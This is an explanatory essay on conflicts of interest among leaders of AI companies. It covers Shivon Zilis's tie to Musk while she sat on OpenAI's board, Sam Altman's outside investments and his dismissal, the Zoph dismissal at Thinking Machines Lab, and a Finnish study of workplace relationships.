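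Altman and Brockman were also poorly placed to judge this question, because Brockman had been Zilis's friend for years and she considered Altman a friend too. The reports of Brockman's testimony don't give a vote count, so it isn't clear whether their two votes decided the matter. No one has shown that they acted in bad faith. But if they had stood aside, the other directors would have made the decision, and several of them wanted her to leave.

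### The Microsoft vote and the resignation

In 2023 Zilis voted for an agreement under which Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI and gained greater rights to some of its intellectual property. Musk later called the deal the moment the other founders "stole the charity". Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, made a point of raising the vote when she questioned Zilis.

Zilis voted for a deal that Musk condemned, which is some evidence that he did not direct her decisions. The evidence is weaker if a director under his influence would have voted the same way. Such a director might have done so if the deal was going to pass anyway, since a lone objection would have achieved nothing and might have led to her losing her seat.

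Some invented numbers show how far such a vote should move an observer. Suppose a director free of an outsider's influence would approve a deal like this nine times in ten, and a director under his influence six times in ten. An observer who starts out evenly divided and then sees a vote in favour should put the chance that the director is free of influence at

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

A vote against would have moved the same observer's estimate much further, down to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 20%. So the Microsoft vote helps Zilis's case only modestly. What Musk wanted from OpenAI's directors when they voted is also uncertain.

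Zilis's view of OpenAI did move closer to Musk's. She testified that it changed after he criticised the investment and after Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, helped restore Altman, whom the board had dismissed in November 2023. She had left the board before Altman's return, so her reaction to it can't have affected her votes.

According to an article republished by Sarkariforms, Zilis texted a friend in February 2023 that she had to resign because Musk's "effort has become well known". Altman had by then discovered that Musk was preparing an AI venture and recruiting OpenAI's staff. Zilis wrote that "there is nothing to be done" when the father of your babies starts a competing effort and is going to recruit from OpenAI.

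OpenAI alleged that Zilis knew of the plan while she was still a director and before it was public. Her words fit that allegation, since an effort can only become well known after it has begun, but neither they nor the other reported evidence shows when she heard of it. If she found out in February, she acted promptly, but if she already knew when she voted on the Microsoft agreement, she should have told the board, because she was helping to decide the finances of a company that her employer was preparing to compete with.

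Besides loyalty to Musk, attachment to the role could also have made her slow to leave. Hinchliffe quotes another text in which she was "bummed" about leaving because the seat had let her keep contributing while raising children. Wanting to keep a valued role is also a secondary interest, and a much more common one.

### The dispute over what Musk was told

OpenAI's lawyers portrayed Zilis as Musk's channel into the company. One of them, William Savitt, said her relationship with Musk had put her in a position to communicate information to him, "which she did" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Asked whether it was part of her job to funnel information to Musk while she was a director, Zilis answered, "Certainly not." She also testified that she did not discuss her work at OpenAI with him once she was on the board.

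The documents that best support OpenAI's account date from before she joined the board. Her 2017 reports to Musk and her February 2018 texts show that she passed him information and was willing to continue. Gold writes that trial evidence indicated she remained a conduit between Musk and OpenAI's leaders until he started his own AI company in 2023. But those leaders had often wanted a conduit. Showing that she breached her duty would require more specific evidence, such as a message she sent as a director that gave Musk confidential board business without her colleagues' consent. Gold, Luciano-Adams and Local News Matters quote no such message.

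OpenAI had a tactical reason to press the point, because part of its defence was that Musk had sued too late. According to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), the cut-off dates for his three claims fell in August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, and Zilis was a director on all three dates. The more she had told Musk by then, the harder it would be for him to say that OpenAI's plans had surprised him. Musk's lawyers had the opposite incentive, which is a reason to be cautious about both accounts.

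When a lawyer asked Zilis whether her loyalties were divided, she replied that she had "an allegiance to the best outcome of AI for humanity". That was close to the correct answer for a director of this non-profit, whose stated mission was to benefit humanity. But it leaves open whether she kept the board's business confidential, because someone could sincerely believe that humanity would be better off if Musk knew what OpenAI was doing. A duty of confidentiality exists partly to stop individual directors from acting on such beliefs on their own.

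### Why the tie mattered for safety

OpenAI's non-profit owned and controlled the business that built and sold its models (Fortune, 2024). The non-profit's directors could dismiss the chief executive, and did so in November 2023. They were therefore the people inside the organisation best placed to stop a release or deal that put revenue ahead of safety.

A board can only do this if managers keep it informed. A manager who suspects that one director will repeat a bad test result to a competitor has a reason, or at least an excuse, to tell the board less. Every director then knows less, including those with no ties. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without first telling the board, four months after the directors learned about the twins. Nothing in the reported testimony gives Zilis's tie as the reason the board wasn't told, and other former directors described a wider habit of withholding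 information from the board.

Leaks can also make a race between laboratories more dangerous. Zilis testified that the four founders had agreed they needed to avoid starting an arms race in AI's early phase. If a competitor learns that OpenAI's next model is nearly ready, it may cut its own testing short to keep up, and OpenAI may respond by doing the same. Both laboratories would then be taking more risk, even if neither had misjudged it.

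The effect on a director's judgement is harder to predict. A close tie to a critic of the company might make her more demanding about safety, and so might a wish to slow the company down for a rival's benefit. Some delays sought for bad reasons could still make a release safer. But colleagues have to work out which objections are sincere, and they may discount sound ones. Zilis said that during her time on the board she grew worried about Altman's candour, citing the ChatGPT launch and the Helion proposal. OpenAI's lawyers could portray her as Musk's ally, which made it easier to dismiss her concerns. Other directors, including Helen Toner, independently raised concerns about how much the board was told, so the complaint doesn't rest on Zilis's word.

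Nobody has shown that the tie changed a safety-relevant decision. The ChatGPT launch never came before the board, so there was no vote for it to influence. The board did vote on the Microsoft agreement, which was relevant to safety in that it funded more powerful models, but Zilis voted for the agreement, and Musk later condemned it.

The tie had one clear effect on oversight in that it ended her service. Some months after she resigned, the board dismissed Altman, saying it had lost confidence in his candour, and reversed the decision within days. It is unclear whether a director with similar doubts would have changed the outcome. But if the board had decided in 2022 what to do if Musk became a competitor, it could have chosen her successor in advance.

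We can infer little from the lack of evidence about safety decisions, because the trial did not set out to examine them. Wang's live updates include a report that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." The lawyers had little reason to investigate what part Zilis had played in each of OpenAI's model tests and releases.

### How the lawsuit ended

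On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury deliberated for about two hours and found that Musk had waited too long to sue. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims the same day, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. She said a substantial amount of evidence supported the finding, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

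The Decoder (2026) noted that the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about time limits and never reached Musk's allegations. The court therefore didn't decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. It also made no finding on Zilis's conduct, and might not have made one even if it had ruled on the merits, because Musk's claims concerned the actions of Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft. The verdict doesn't imply that Zilis kept Musk informed, since he had other ways of learning about OpenAI's plans. Documents at the trial showed that he had known of its for-profit subsidiary and considered investing in it.

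Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. In July 2026, International Business Times Australia still described the appeal as something he had vowed to do. MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported a notice of appeal that month in a separate case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

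## A chief executive's outside investments: Sam Altman and OpenAI

Sam Altman's stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI were worth more than $2 billion, according to GeekWire, which cited financial disclosures from the trial that also examined Shivon Zilis's tie to Elon Musk. He holds no direct equity in OpenAI.

Boards of listed companies tend to bar top executives from holding large stakes in outside ventures and to pay them partly in company shares, according to an April 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation carried in Mint's *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line*. Altman's arrangement is the reverse, and dates from OpenAI's years as a pure non-profit. OpenAI paid him $66,000 in 2024. His wealth comes from a portfolio of hundreds of start-ups, which he built while running the investment firm Y Combinator. He has pledged start-up shares as collateral for a JPMorgan credit line,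 which he uses to invest in other companies.

A chief executive without shares has one less reason to rush a model out, since a successful launch doesn't directly make him richer. But some of the companies Altman has invested in sell things that OpenAI needs more of as it grows. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) lists Helion (fusion), Cerebras (chips) and Stripe (payments) as firms that deal with OpenAI and in which he has a stake. So he can still gain from OpenAI's growth through its suppliers, and it is harder for outsiders to work out how much.

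### Helion

Helion wants to build power plants that run on nuclear fusion, the reaction that heats the sun. Nobody has yet made fusion a commercial source of electricity. Altman became a shareholder in 2014 and chairman in 2015, and invested $375 million in 2021. He confirmed in court that he owns roughly a third of the company, a stake worth about $1.65 billion in late 2025.

When OpenAI's board considered a large power agreement with Helion, Altman and Brockman disclosed their stakes and did not vote, but Zilis was still uneasy. According to Local News Matters, she testified that the proposal was "super out of left field" and a "major bet on a speculative technology", unlike the other deals the board had considered. The disclosure gave her a reason to examine the deal more closely, but she could not know from it whether Altman would have favoured Helion without owning part of it.

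The idea had a business case. OpenAI needs enormous amounts of electricity, and Microsoft has separately agreed to buy power from Helion's first plant from 2028. OpenAI signed an agreement with Helion in 2024, which Altman described as giving it the opportunity to buy power later. By May 2026, OpenAI had not bought any. Zilis left the board in 2023, so it is unclear whether this was the agreement she had seen.

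Altman's most troublesome proposal came later, when Helion had missed its 2024 target of producing more electricity than it consumed and was running short of cash. He asked OpenAI to lead Helion's next funding round with roughly $500 million, at a valuation of about $35 billion. A round announced in January 2025 had valued the company at $5.4 billion. If his stake was worth $1.65 billion at that valuation, OpenAI's investment would have helped raise its paper value by nearly $9 billion, to more than $10 billion. He couldn't easily have turned that gain into cash, but a higher paper value is useful to someone who borrows against his shares.

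Mint reports that employees who considered the request doubted that Helion's technology would work, and that some stayed out of a Slack channel set up to discuss it because they feared their comments might end up in court. OpenAI turned down the investment.

OpenAI agreed to a contract giving it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, as much as 25 Hoover Dams generate. Helion's first commercial plant is initially meant to produce 50 megawatts, a thousandth of that. Helion cited the contract to investors, and in June 2026 it raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion, according to Tech Times' *Helion Raises $465 Million at $15.5 Billion* (2026). At that valuation, Altman's stake would be worth about $4.6 billion if he had neither bought nor sold shares.

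If OpenAI has the right to buy power from Helion but no duty to, the contract may cost OpenAI very little, which makes it easy to defend from OpenAI's side. The contract also benefits Helion's shareholders, who can show investors a famous customer. A reviewer who asks only whether OpenAI could lose money will miss that benefit.

Altman stepped down as Helion's chairman on 23 March 2026. Observer's *Sam Altman Resets OpenAI and Personal Priorities Ahead of High-Stakes IPO* (2026) describes this as clearing a potential conflict, but it cleared only part of one. Although he no longer has a director's duty to act in Helion's interest, he kept his shares, which are the larger concern.

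### What recusal leaves open

Altman testified that he consistently recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion. When Steven Molo, a lawyer for Musk, asked what that meant in practice, Altman said his recusal covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms".

By the time a company reaches those steps, someone has already chosen the deal from among the alternatives, gathered facts about it and picked people to assess it. Altman himself proposed the $500 million investment. A recusal that begins only when colleagues vote allows the person with the interest to propose the deal and to tell them how the technology is progressing. Helion publishes no research and guards access to its machines, so OpenAI's staff had few independent ways to check such an account.

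The employees who assessed Helion also knew that Altman was their boss. Nobody has reported that he chose them or pressed them for a favourable answer, and their doubts evidently reached whoever made the decision. OpenAI reached the right decision, or at least a cautious one, but some employees avoided the discussion because they feared a lawsuit, so they couldn't contribute what they knew.

The power to propose is considerable even when the reviewers are honest. Say they catch nine bad deals in ten. A single bad proposal from the chief executive's portfolio then has a 10% chance of getting through. If he brings them ten over several years, the chance that at least one gets through is

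1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

Altman has invested in hundreds of start-ups, so proposals for OpenAI to do business with companies linked to him are likely to keep coming. In the summer of 2025 he asked Stoke Space, a rocket maker, whether it wanted to work with OpenAI on data centres in space, and he proposed that OpenAI buy the company or take a controlling stake. His husband had invested in Stoke through what is now the couple's family office. People close to OpenAI said in December that talks about a purchase or controlling stake were no longer active, though discussions about a launch agreement continued in 2026. OpenAI did invest in Merge Labs, a brain-implant company that Altman helped to start. He sits on its board but owns no equity in it, according to his spokesperson, so his interest in its success comes from loyalty and reputation.

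Altman also said that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI went on securing energy and computing power, work he did while chairing Helion. A chief executive who recuses himself from dealings with Helion can still negotiate with its competitors, which include every other power company. If he drives too hard a bargain and the talks fail, OpenAI will need another supplier, possibly Helion. There is no sign that Altman did this on purpose, but a recusal that names only Helion doesn't cover his decisions about other suppliers.

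It also doesn't cover dealings with OpenAI's investors. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI when Altman asked it to join Helion's 2025 funding round. SoftBank agreed, and its chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the matter personally. This didn't require a vote at OpenAI. SoftBank may simply have liked Helion, but it may also have thought that refusing would harm a much bigger deal. That possibility alone gave OpenAI's directors reason to want to know about the request.

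A wider recusal would start earlier, with the decision whether OpenAI needed fusion power at all. Someone without a stake would make that decision, ask several suppliers for terms, and report to directors on the audit committee. Altman could answer written questions, with each answer marked as coming from a shareholder. Brockman couldn't take his place, because he has his own stake in Helion. He also holds stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund, as the House Oversight Committee (2026) noted from disclosures at the trial.

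### Reddit

The Reddit deal shows why a board might not want such a strict rule. OpenAI pays for access to Reddit posts, and Altman had a significant personal stake in Reddit. Molo valued the deal at $200 million. Altman testified that it grew out of mediation under the threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to take part because he had the most context.

On this account, the directors knew about Altman's interest and decided that his knowledge was worth the risk. OpenAI also publicly disclosed that he was a shareholder when it announced the partnership in May 2024, and said that its chief operating officer had led the deal and its independent directors had approved it. The announcement and the testimony may both be accurate, since Altman could have helped settle the dispute while someone else led the negotiations. But a reader of the announcement would probably have assumed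 that he had not been involved in the deal.

Altman has equity in Reddit but no direct equity in OpenAI, so a higher payment to Reddit benefits him financially at OpenAI's expense. The directors could have used what he knew without sending him to negotiate, for example by having him brief the negotiator. It isn't known whether they considered this.

### The Startup Fund

The OpenAI Startup Fund, launched in 2021, invests in young AI companies with money from Microsoft and other outside backers. Despite the fund's name, OpenAI did not own it. Altman was its general partner, the party that legally controls a fund and chooses its investments.

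In May 2024, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who joined OpenAI's board in late 2021, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that Altman had not told the directors he owned the fund, and that he had presented himself as an independent board member with no financial interest in the company. OpenAI had said in February that it wanted to start quickly, that putting the fund in Altman's name was the easiest way to do so, and that the arrangement was always meant to be temporary. It moved control to another partner in March.

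Altman said in court that he had never received any money from the fund, and that he had held the role temporarily because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity (Lopatto, 2026).

These accounts don't contradict each other. Altman could have earned nothing from the fund and still have failed to tell the board that he controlled it. OpenAI explained why the fund was in his name, but Toner's complaint was about what directors knew. Control matters even without profit because a general partner can decide which start-ups get money and a valuable association with OpenAI. Directors may also check a colleague less closely if they are told he is independent.

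The Startup Fund is the only one of the three matters that a former director says was kept from the board. Directors knew about Altman's interest in Helion and, by his account, about Reddit. The general charge that he hid his investments can obscure this difference. However, Mint reports that some of the directors who dismissed him felt they knew too little about his start-up holdings to understand how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals.

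### The dismissal and the testimony on safety

The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and reinstated him the following Tuesday. Toner and two other directors left the board. At the trial, former directors said the reason for the dismissal was a pattern of behaviour concerning his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman spoke of "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" and said he was "not trying to deceive the board" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

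In a video deposition that Musk's lawyers played to the jury, Toner said that Altman had not given OpenAI's board of directors "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of the company's products. Her examples concerned the Deployment Safety Board, a separate body that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review potentially risky models before release.

Press reports of the trial are loose with product names. ChatGPT is OpenAI's chatbot, while GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo are models that ran underneath it. Local News Matters writes "ChatGPT-4" for GPT-4 and "ChatGPT-4 turbo" for GPT-4 Turbo. With the names corrected, Toner described two episodes:

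- Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 without the Deployment Safety Board's approval, and the directors learned of this only afterwards. This was apparently the launch in India that *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists among the warning signs that preceded the dismissal.
- OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 without a review by the Deployment Safety Board. Altman told the directors that it didn't need one.

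Microsoft made the first release, so the complaint against Altman is about what he told the directors and when. OpenAI made the second itself, but that broke the rules only if they required a review of an updated model. Altman may have believed that they did not.

A third episode is harder to explain as a disagreement about the rules. According to Courthouse News, Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that Altman told the board three variants of ChatGPT had gone through the Deployment Safety Board when only one had. If her memory is right, the directors were given false information about which variants had been reviewed, though Altman might have been misinformed himself. He denied misleading anyone in the company.

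Both women had voted to dismiss Altman and had their own decision to defend, and Musk's lawyers chose which parts of Toner's deposition the jury would see. But the women testified under oath about specific events that documents could confirm or refute. No one has connected either release with an injury or an accident. The women described harm to oversight, since directors can't ask for a test to be run if they don't know that it never took place.

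Toner compared making AI models to alchemy, according to Lopatto. There is no standard test whose score directors could ask for, so they depend on managers to tell them which tests were run, what went wrong and how much doubt remained. McCauley worried that the non-profit's oversight of the business was weakening just as the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher", The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

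Toner had also clashed more personally with Altman over a paper she co-wrote in October 2023, which mentioned criticism of how easily users could get round the safety rules in OpenAI's products. He asked to speak to her and was concerned about the paper because the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI. A chief executive may reasonably object when a director criticises the company during an investigation, but a director who expects such a conversation each time she writes about safety may write less about it.

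### The WilmerHale review

After Altman's return, OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review his dismissal. The firm interviewed former directors and dozens of other people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the previous board, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. The firm also found that the previous board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

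When Toner spoke about the Startup Fund in 2024, OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, expressed disappointment that she was revisiting these issues and pointed to the review's finding on safety. But that finding concerns why the directors dismissed Altman, and it doesn't settle whether he gave them accurate safety information. They might have dismissed him because they no longer believed what he told them on any subject, including safety, without thinking that a particular product was dangerous. This explanation fits both WilmerHale's conclusion and Toner's testimony.

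The review's summary included no finding on Altman's outside investments. OpenAI has not published the full results, and the judge excluded the review from Musk's trial.

Along with the summary, OpenAI announced new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, a whistleblower hotline and additional board committees. An audit committee was to review potential conflicts involving directors and officers, including Altman. OpenAI never disclosed the details of the policy or, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI’s Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* (2026), the committee's findings.

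The 2026 Helion proposal would be a good test of that policy, but outsiders cannot read the policy. It may allow an officer to propose that OpenAI invest in a company he partly owns, as long as he leaves the final decision to others. If so, the rules are weak at the point where Altman had the most influence. Or the policy may forbid such proposals, and either the board granted an exception or nobody enforced it. OpenAI could show which is true by publishing the rule, without revealing anything about Altman's finances.

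### Are the two complaints connected?

The complaints are that Altman told the board too little about his outside interests and too little about safety. Either could be true without the other. They would be connected if he had withheld a safety problem or skipped a review because of what he stood to gain from another company, but none of the reported testimony shows that he did.

The financial motive would also have been weak. Releasing GPT-4 Turbo without a review could have helped Helion only indirectly, by increasing OpenAI's need for electricity years before Helion had a plant to supply it. Competition, impatience and a belief that the model was safe are more likely reasons for haste, and a chief executive with no outside investments would have had the same reasons.

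The link seems stronger for decisions about scale. When OpenAI commits to buying more electricity and chips, companies in which Altman has a stake can profit. The commitment also affects safety, because it makes a long pause in development more expensive. But every leading AI developer has been buying as much computing power as it can get, so OpenAI's purchases are weak evidence that his investments influenced them.

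OpenAI's conduct later in 2026 is modest evidence against the theory. It paused the training of its most capable models, and Altman postponed its stock market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions", as Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026) reported. OpenAI had lost $39 billion in 2025 and needed the money. Someone determined to protect his suppliers' sales would have had reasons to avoid both steps, but the pressure on OpenAI after that summer's security incidents was strong enough to explain them.

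The two complaints do share a practical problem, the board's reliance on Altman for information. Directors who let a chief executive propose deals with his own companies have to trust him to describe those deals fairly. Toner and McCauley testified that they could not rely on what Altman told them about safety. If they were right, the board needed its own sources of information on both subjects, and recusing him from votes would not have provided them.

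In March 2026 Altman reportedly gave up direct oversight of OpenAI's safety and security teams to concentrate on capital, supply chains and data centres. According to Observer, which cites The Information, the safety team moved to the research division under Mark Chen and the security team to the scaling division under Brockman. This puts some distance between Altman's investments and the people who test models. The gain is smaller for security, because Brockman shares some of those investments and is responsible for building more computing capacity. Both divisions are still part of the company Altman leads.

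### Congress, the states and the SEC

The Wall Street Journal's investigation prompted two political responses within a month. On 8 May 2026 James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman about possible conflicts of interest when non-profits invest in start-ups and other companies. He asked whether such investments artificially inflate the value of companies in which an executive has a stake. He also requested a briefing from the OpenAI officer who oversees the audit committee, and documents since 2015 on that committee and the company's conflict policies. He set a deadline of 22 May.

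In his letter, Comer requested information but did not issue a subpoena or demand that Altman testify. His account of Helion came from the Journal, so it doesn't corroborate the Journal's reporting. He also didn't mention AI safety. It is unclear whether OpenAI supplied the requested documents, which would include the conflict policy that outsiders have never seen.

Four days later a group of Republican state attorneys general wrote to the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO* names six states, while Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) counts ten signatories, led by Austin Knudsen of Montana. They asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings closely before the company sold shares to the public. They argued that state pension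 funds would be "forced buyers" because funds that track a market index have to buy shares in the companies in it.

The attorneys general accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing", which no court has found. They also argued that without equity in OpenAI he has only limited reason to care about its financial performance. Giving him a large block of shares would meet that objection and suit pension funds, but it would also give him a direct reason to favour early releases, which might be worse for safety.

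Politics may have influenced the timing of the letters. Comer had supported Musk's work on cutting government spending, and Musk's critics say that he and other rivals of OpenAI are trying to turn regulators against the company. This is a reason to discount the letters' tone, but it has little bearing on the underlying facts, many of which Altman confirmed under oath.

Bret Taylor testified in court on 11 May that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his involvement in other companies. Altman said the next day that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself as appropriate, The Mendocino Voice reports. Taylor chairs the board that receives these disclosures, so he is well placed to know about them. But he joined it only after Altman's dismissal, so he can speak to what Altman told the new directors but not to Toner's complaint about the Startup Fund,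 which concerned the previous board.

A week later, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, which left all of this undecided. Attention then moved to OpenAI's stock market listing, because a company that sells shares to the public has to describe its dealings with its own executives. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI confidentially filed a draft prospectus in June. In September, Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" and pushed the listing back to 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). The safety reason he gave may be entirely sincere, but the delay also means that the public will wait longer for an official account of his interests, unless OpenAI publishes one first.

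Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that by the end of October, twenty House Democrats had also written to Altman, asking him to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on its models in place until independent oversight exists. Unlike Comer, who had asked about money, they were writing about safety.

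## A relationship between colleagues: the dismissal at Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, left in late 2024 and founded Thinking Machines Lab with several former colleagues. One of them, Barret Zoph, became the new company's chief technology officer. On 14 January 2026 Murati dismissed him, and OpenAI announced the same day that it had hired him back. News outlets then reported that Murati had learned the previous summer of a relationship between Zoph and a colleague.

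No report links the relationship to a safety-relevant decision. Thinking Machines had released only one product by then, a tool called Tinker for adapting existing models, so the relationship had few releases to influence. The case is more useful as evidence about trust between leaders and about how little outsiders can learn from a dismissal.

### What happened and what is in dispute

The Independent's *Co-founder of $12 billion AI startup fired after relationship with junior colleague* summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting on the relationship. The Journal's sources said Murati discovered it in summer 2025 and Zoph denied it before confirming it. Press reports differ on the colleague's seniority but agree that the colleague did not report to Zoph. Zoph took a break and returned in July as a technical contributor with fewer responsibilities. He told the Journal that managers commonly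 go back to such work.

According to the Journal, Zoph and two others met Murati two days before the dismissal and asked her to give him more say in decisions. She asked why he hadn't been doing his job in recent months. Zoph has said he worked as a contributor for two months, took part in several projects, and took time off in the winter because of an illness and a death in his family.

Zoph and the company disagree about why he lost his job. He said Thinking Machines dismissed him "only after it learned I would be leaving the company" and never cited poor performance or unethical conduct to him. OpenAI's account supports him on the order of events. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) quotes a memo to OpenAI's staff from Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications. Simo wrote that Zoph had told Murati on Monday that he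 was considering leaving, and that Murati had fired him on Wednesday, the day of the memo. The tense meeting also took place that Monday.

Reports of what Murati told her staff vary. Kahn and Goldman cite a report that she gave the reason as "unethical conduct". A person familiar with the matter told The Information that she blamed poor performance and speaking with competitors. She doesn't name the relationship in any of these accounts, and she may well have given several reasons. Zoph's denial doesn't contradict the accounts, because it concerns what the company told him, and an employer can give staff a reason it never gave the person it dismissed.

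### The cost of a denial

Zoph may have had no duty to disclose the relationship, since none of the reports mentions a company rule requiring it. Denying it was more serious, because colleagues who learn that a leader has denied something true have reason to doubt his other answers, including those about delays, test results and dealings with competitors. They may then check everything he tells them, which is slow, or stop relying on him.

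If the Journal's sources are right, Murati had already learned that one of Zoph's answers was false by the time he asked for more authority in January. It is unclear how much of her distrust came from the denial rather than his output. But the denial must have made the conversation about his output harder, because it gave her less reason to accept his explanation.

If Zoph had disclosed the relationship earlier, the company could have handled it fairly simply, by agreeing with him that he would take no part in decisions about the colleague's pay, promotion or projects. Because he disclosed it only after denying it, the company also had to deal with the question of his honesty, which a change in reporting lines could not resolve.

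### Misconduct or a commercial dispute?

Thinking Machines kept Zoph on for roughly six months after learning of the relationship, so the relationship alone is unlikely to explain why he lost his job when he did. In January he asked for more power and said he might leave, which favours his account of the timing. But an employer may put up with a founder's shortcomings until he starts talking to a competitor, and "unethical conduct" could refer to those talks.

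"Speaking with competitors" is just as vague, since it could mean a job interview or a leak. The Decoder's *OpenAI brings back three top researchers from Mira Murati's startup Thinking Machines* cites one unnamed source who alleged that Zoph had passed confidential company information to competitors, but it offers no evidence for the claim.

Each company also had a commercial reason to prefer its own version. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus* reported that the company was seeking money at a valuation of $50 billion and that some of its investors were "rattled" by the departures. Investors may worry less about a founder the company dismissed for misconduct than about one who would rather work for a rival. OpenAI had just put its new hire in charge of other people and needed its staff to trust him.

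Two other researchers, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, left for OpenAI on the same day as Zoph, and no report accuses either of misconduct. Kahn and Goldman suggest that higher pay, better access to computing power and frustration over unclear product plans may have led to the departures. OpenAI might therefore have recruited Zoph even if his relationship had never become known.

A written finding would help to separate the two explanations if someone outside the dispute made it before the company knew about the job talks. Once an employer learns that someone is leaving for a rival, even an accurate accusation looks like retaliation. None of the reports mentions such a finding or any formal investigation.

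### What OpenAI and Google made of it

The Information reported that Simo announced the hiring about an hour after Murati posted publicly about Zoph's departure. Simo said it had been "in the works for several weeks", so OpenAI had largely decided on it before Murati gave her staff any reason for the dismissal. In her memo, Simo acknowledged the reports of unethical conduct and wrote, "We do not share these concerns." It is unclear from the quoted passage whether OpenAI had looked into the reports.

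Zoph reported directly to Simo, and Metz and Schoenholz reported to Zoph. Fortune (2026) reports that he became head of enterprise sales and left in June after five months. Google then hired him as a vice-president of research, and a spokesperson welcomed his expertise in training its Gemini models, according to Cadena 3's *Barret Zoph, cofundador de Thinking Machines, se une a Google*.

An outsider can't infer from the hiring that OpenAI and Google made their own enquiries and found nothing wrong, though they may have. Companies that compete this hard for a few researchers might have hired him anyway. The same would be true in a case that did concern safety. If a laboratory dismissed a researcher for hiding a bad test result, a rival could announce his new job before anyone there had asked to see the evidence, so the threat of dismissal would do little to deter a researcher who had another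 offer.

### The Finnish study

The most detailed evidence on how such relationships affect a workplace comes from *Dating and Breaking Up with the Boss* (Macdonald, Montonen and Nix, 2024), which used Finnish tax records for all residents aged 15 to 70 from 1988 to 2018. The records show where each person worked, what they earned and whom they lived with, so the economists could find couples who had worked in the same place before moving in together. They treated the two years before the move as the dating period because surveys suggest that most couples move in together within two years of meeting.

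Their main comparison was between 1,010 women who began a relationship with a male manager in their own workplace and 11,506 who began one with a male manager who worked elsewhere. None of the women were managers themselves. Before the relationships began, the two groups' earnings had grown in parallel. Afterwards the women with a partner in their own workplace gained about €2,000 a year more than the others, or 6% of their earlier earnings.

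The size of the gain depends on the comparison. When the economists matched each woman with a similar one whose partner was a manager elsewhere, the gain rose to 9%. When they instead used similar women in the same workplace who were not dating a manager, the gain reached nearly €6,000 by the time the couple moved in together. The economists trust that last figure less, because the relationship may also have affected the women in the comparison group. Women who dated a colleague of roughly equal rank gained about €1,500, half as much as women who dated a manager when both gains are measured the same way. Men who dated female managers gained more than women who dated managers, but there were far fewer of these men.

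The gain could come from favouritism or from an experienced partner's useful advice. If advice explained it, a woman should have kept the gain when her partner left for another employer, but the estimated gain was only €262 for women whose partner had left, compared with €2,875 for those whose partner had stayed. Women who changed employers themselves kept about half of the usual gain. Nix (2025) writes in *Power, love and paychecks* that the gain disappears entirely if the manager leaves. That is too definite, because the standard error on the €262 is so large that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about €2,400 to a gain of about €2,900. The evidence points towards favouritism without proving it, and the paper acknowledges that some of the gain may reflect mentoring or skills useful only at that firm.

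The women lost far more from break-ups than they had gained from the relationships. The economists compared 728 women who separated from a manager in their own workplace with 9,273 who separated from a manager elsewhere. In the year after the break-up, the first group's earnings fell by nearly €6,000, or 18%, relative to the second, and their employment fell by 13 percentage points. The losses lasted at least four years. These groups were less alike than those in the dating comparison, since 38% of the first had a degree, compared with 62% of the second. Some of the women may have got their jobs through the partner they later separated from.

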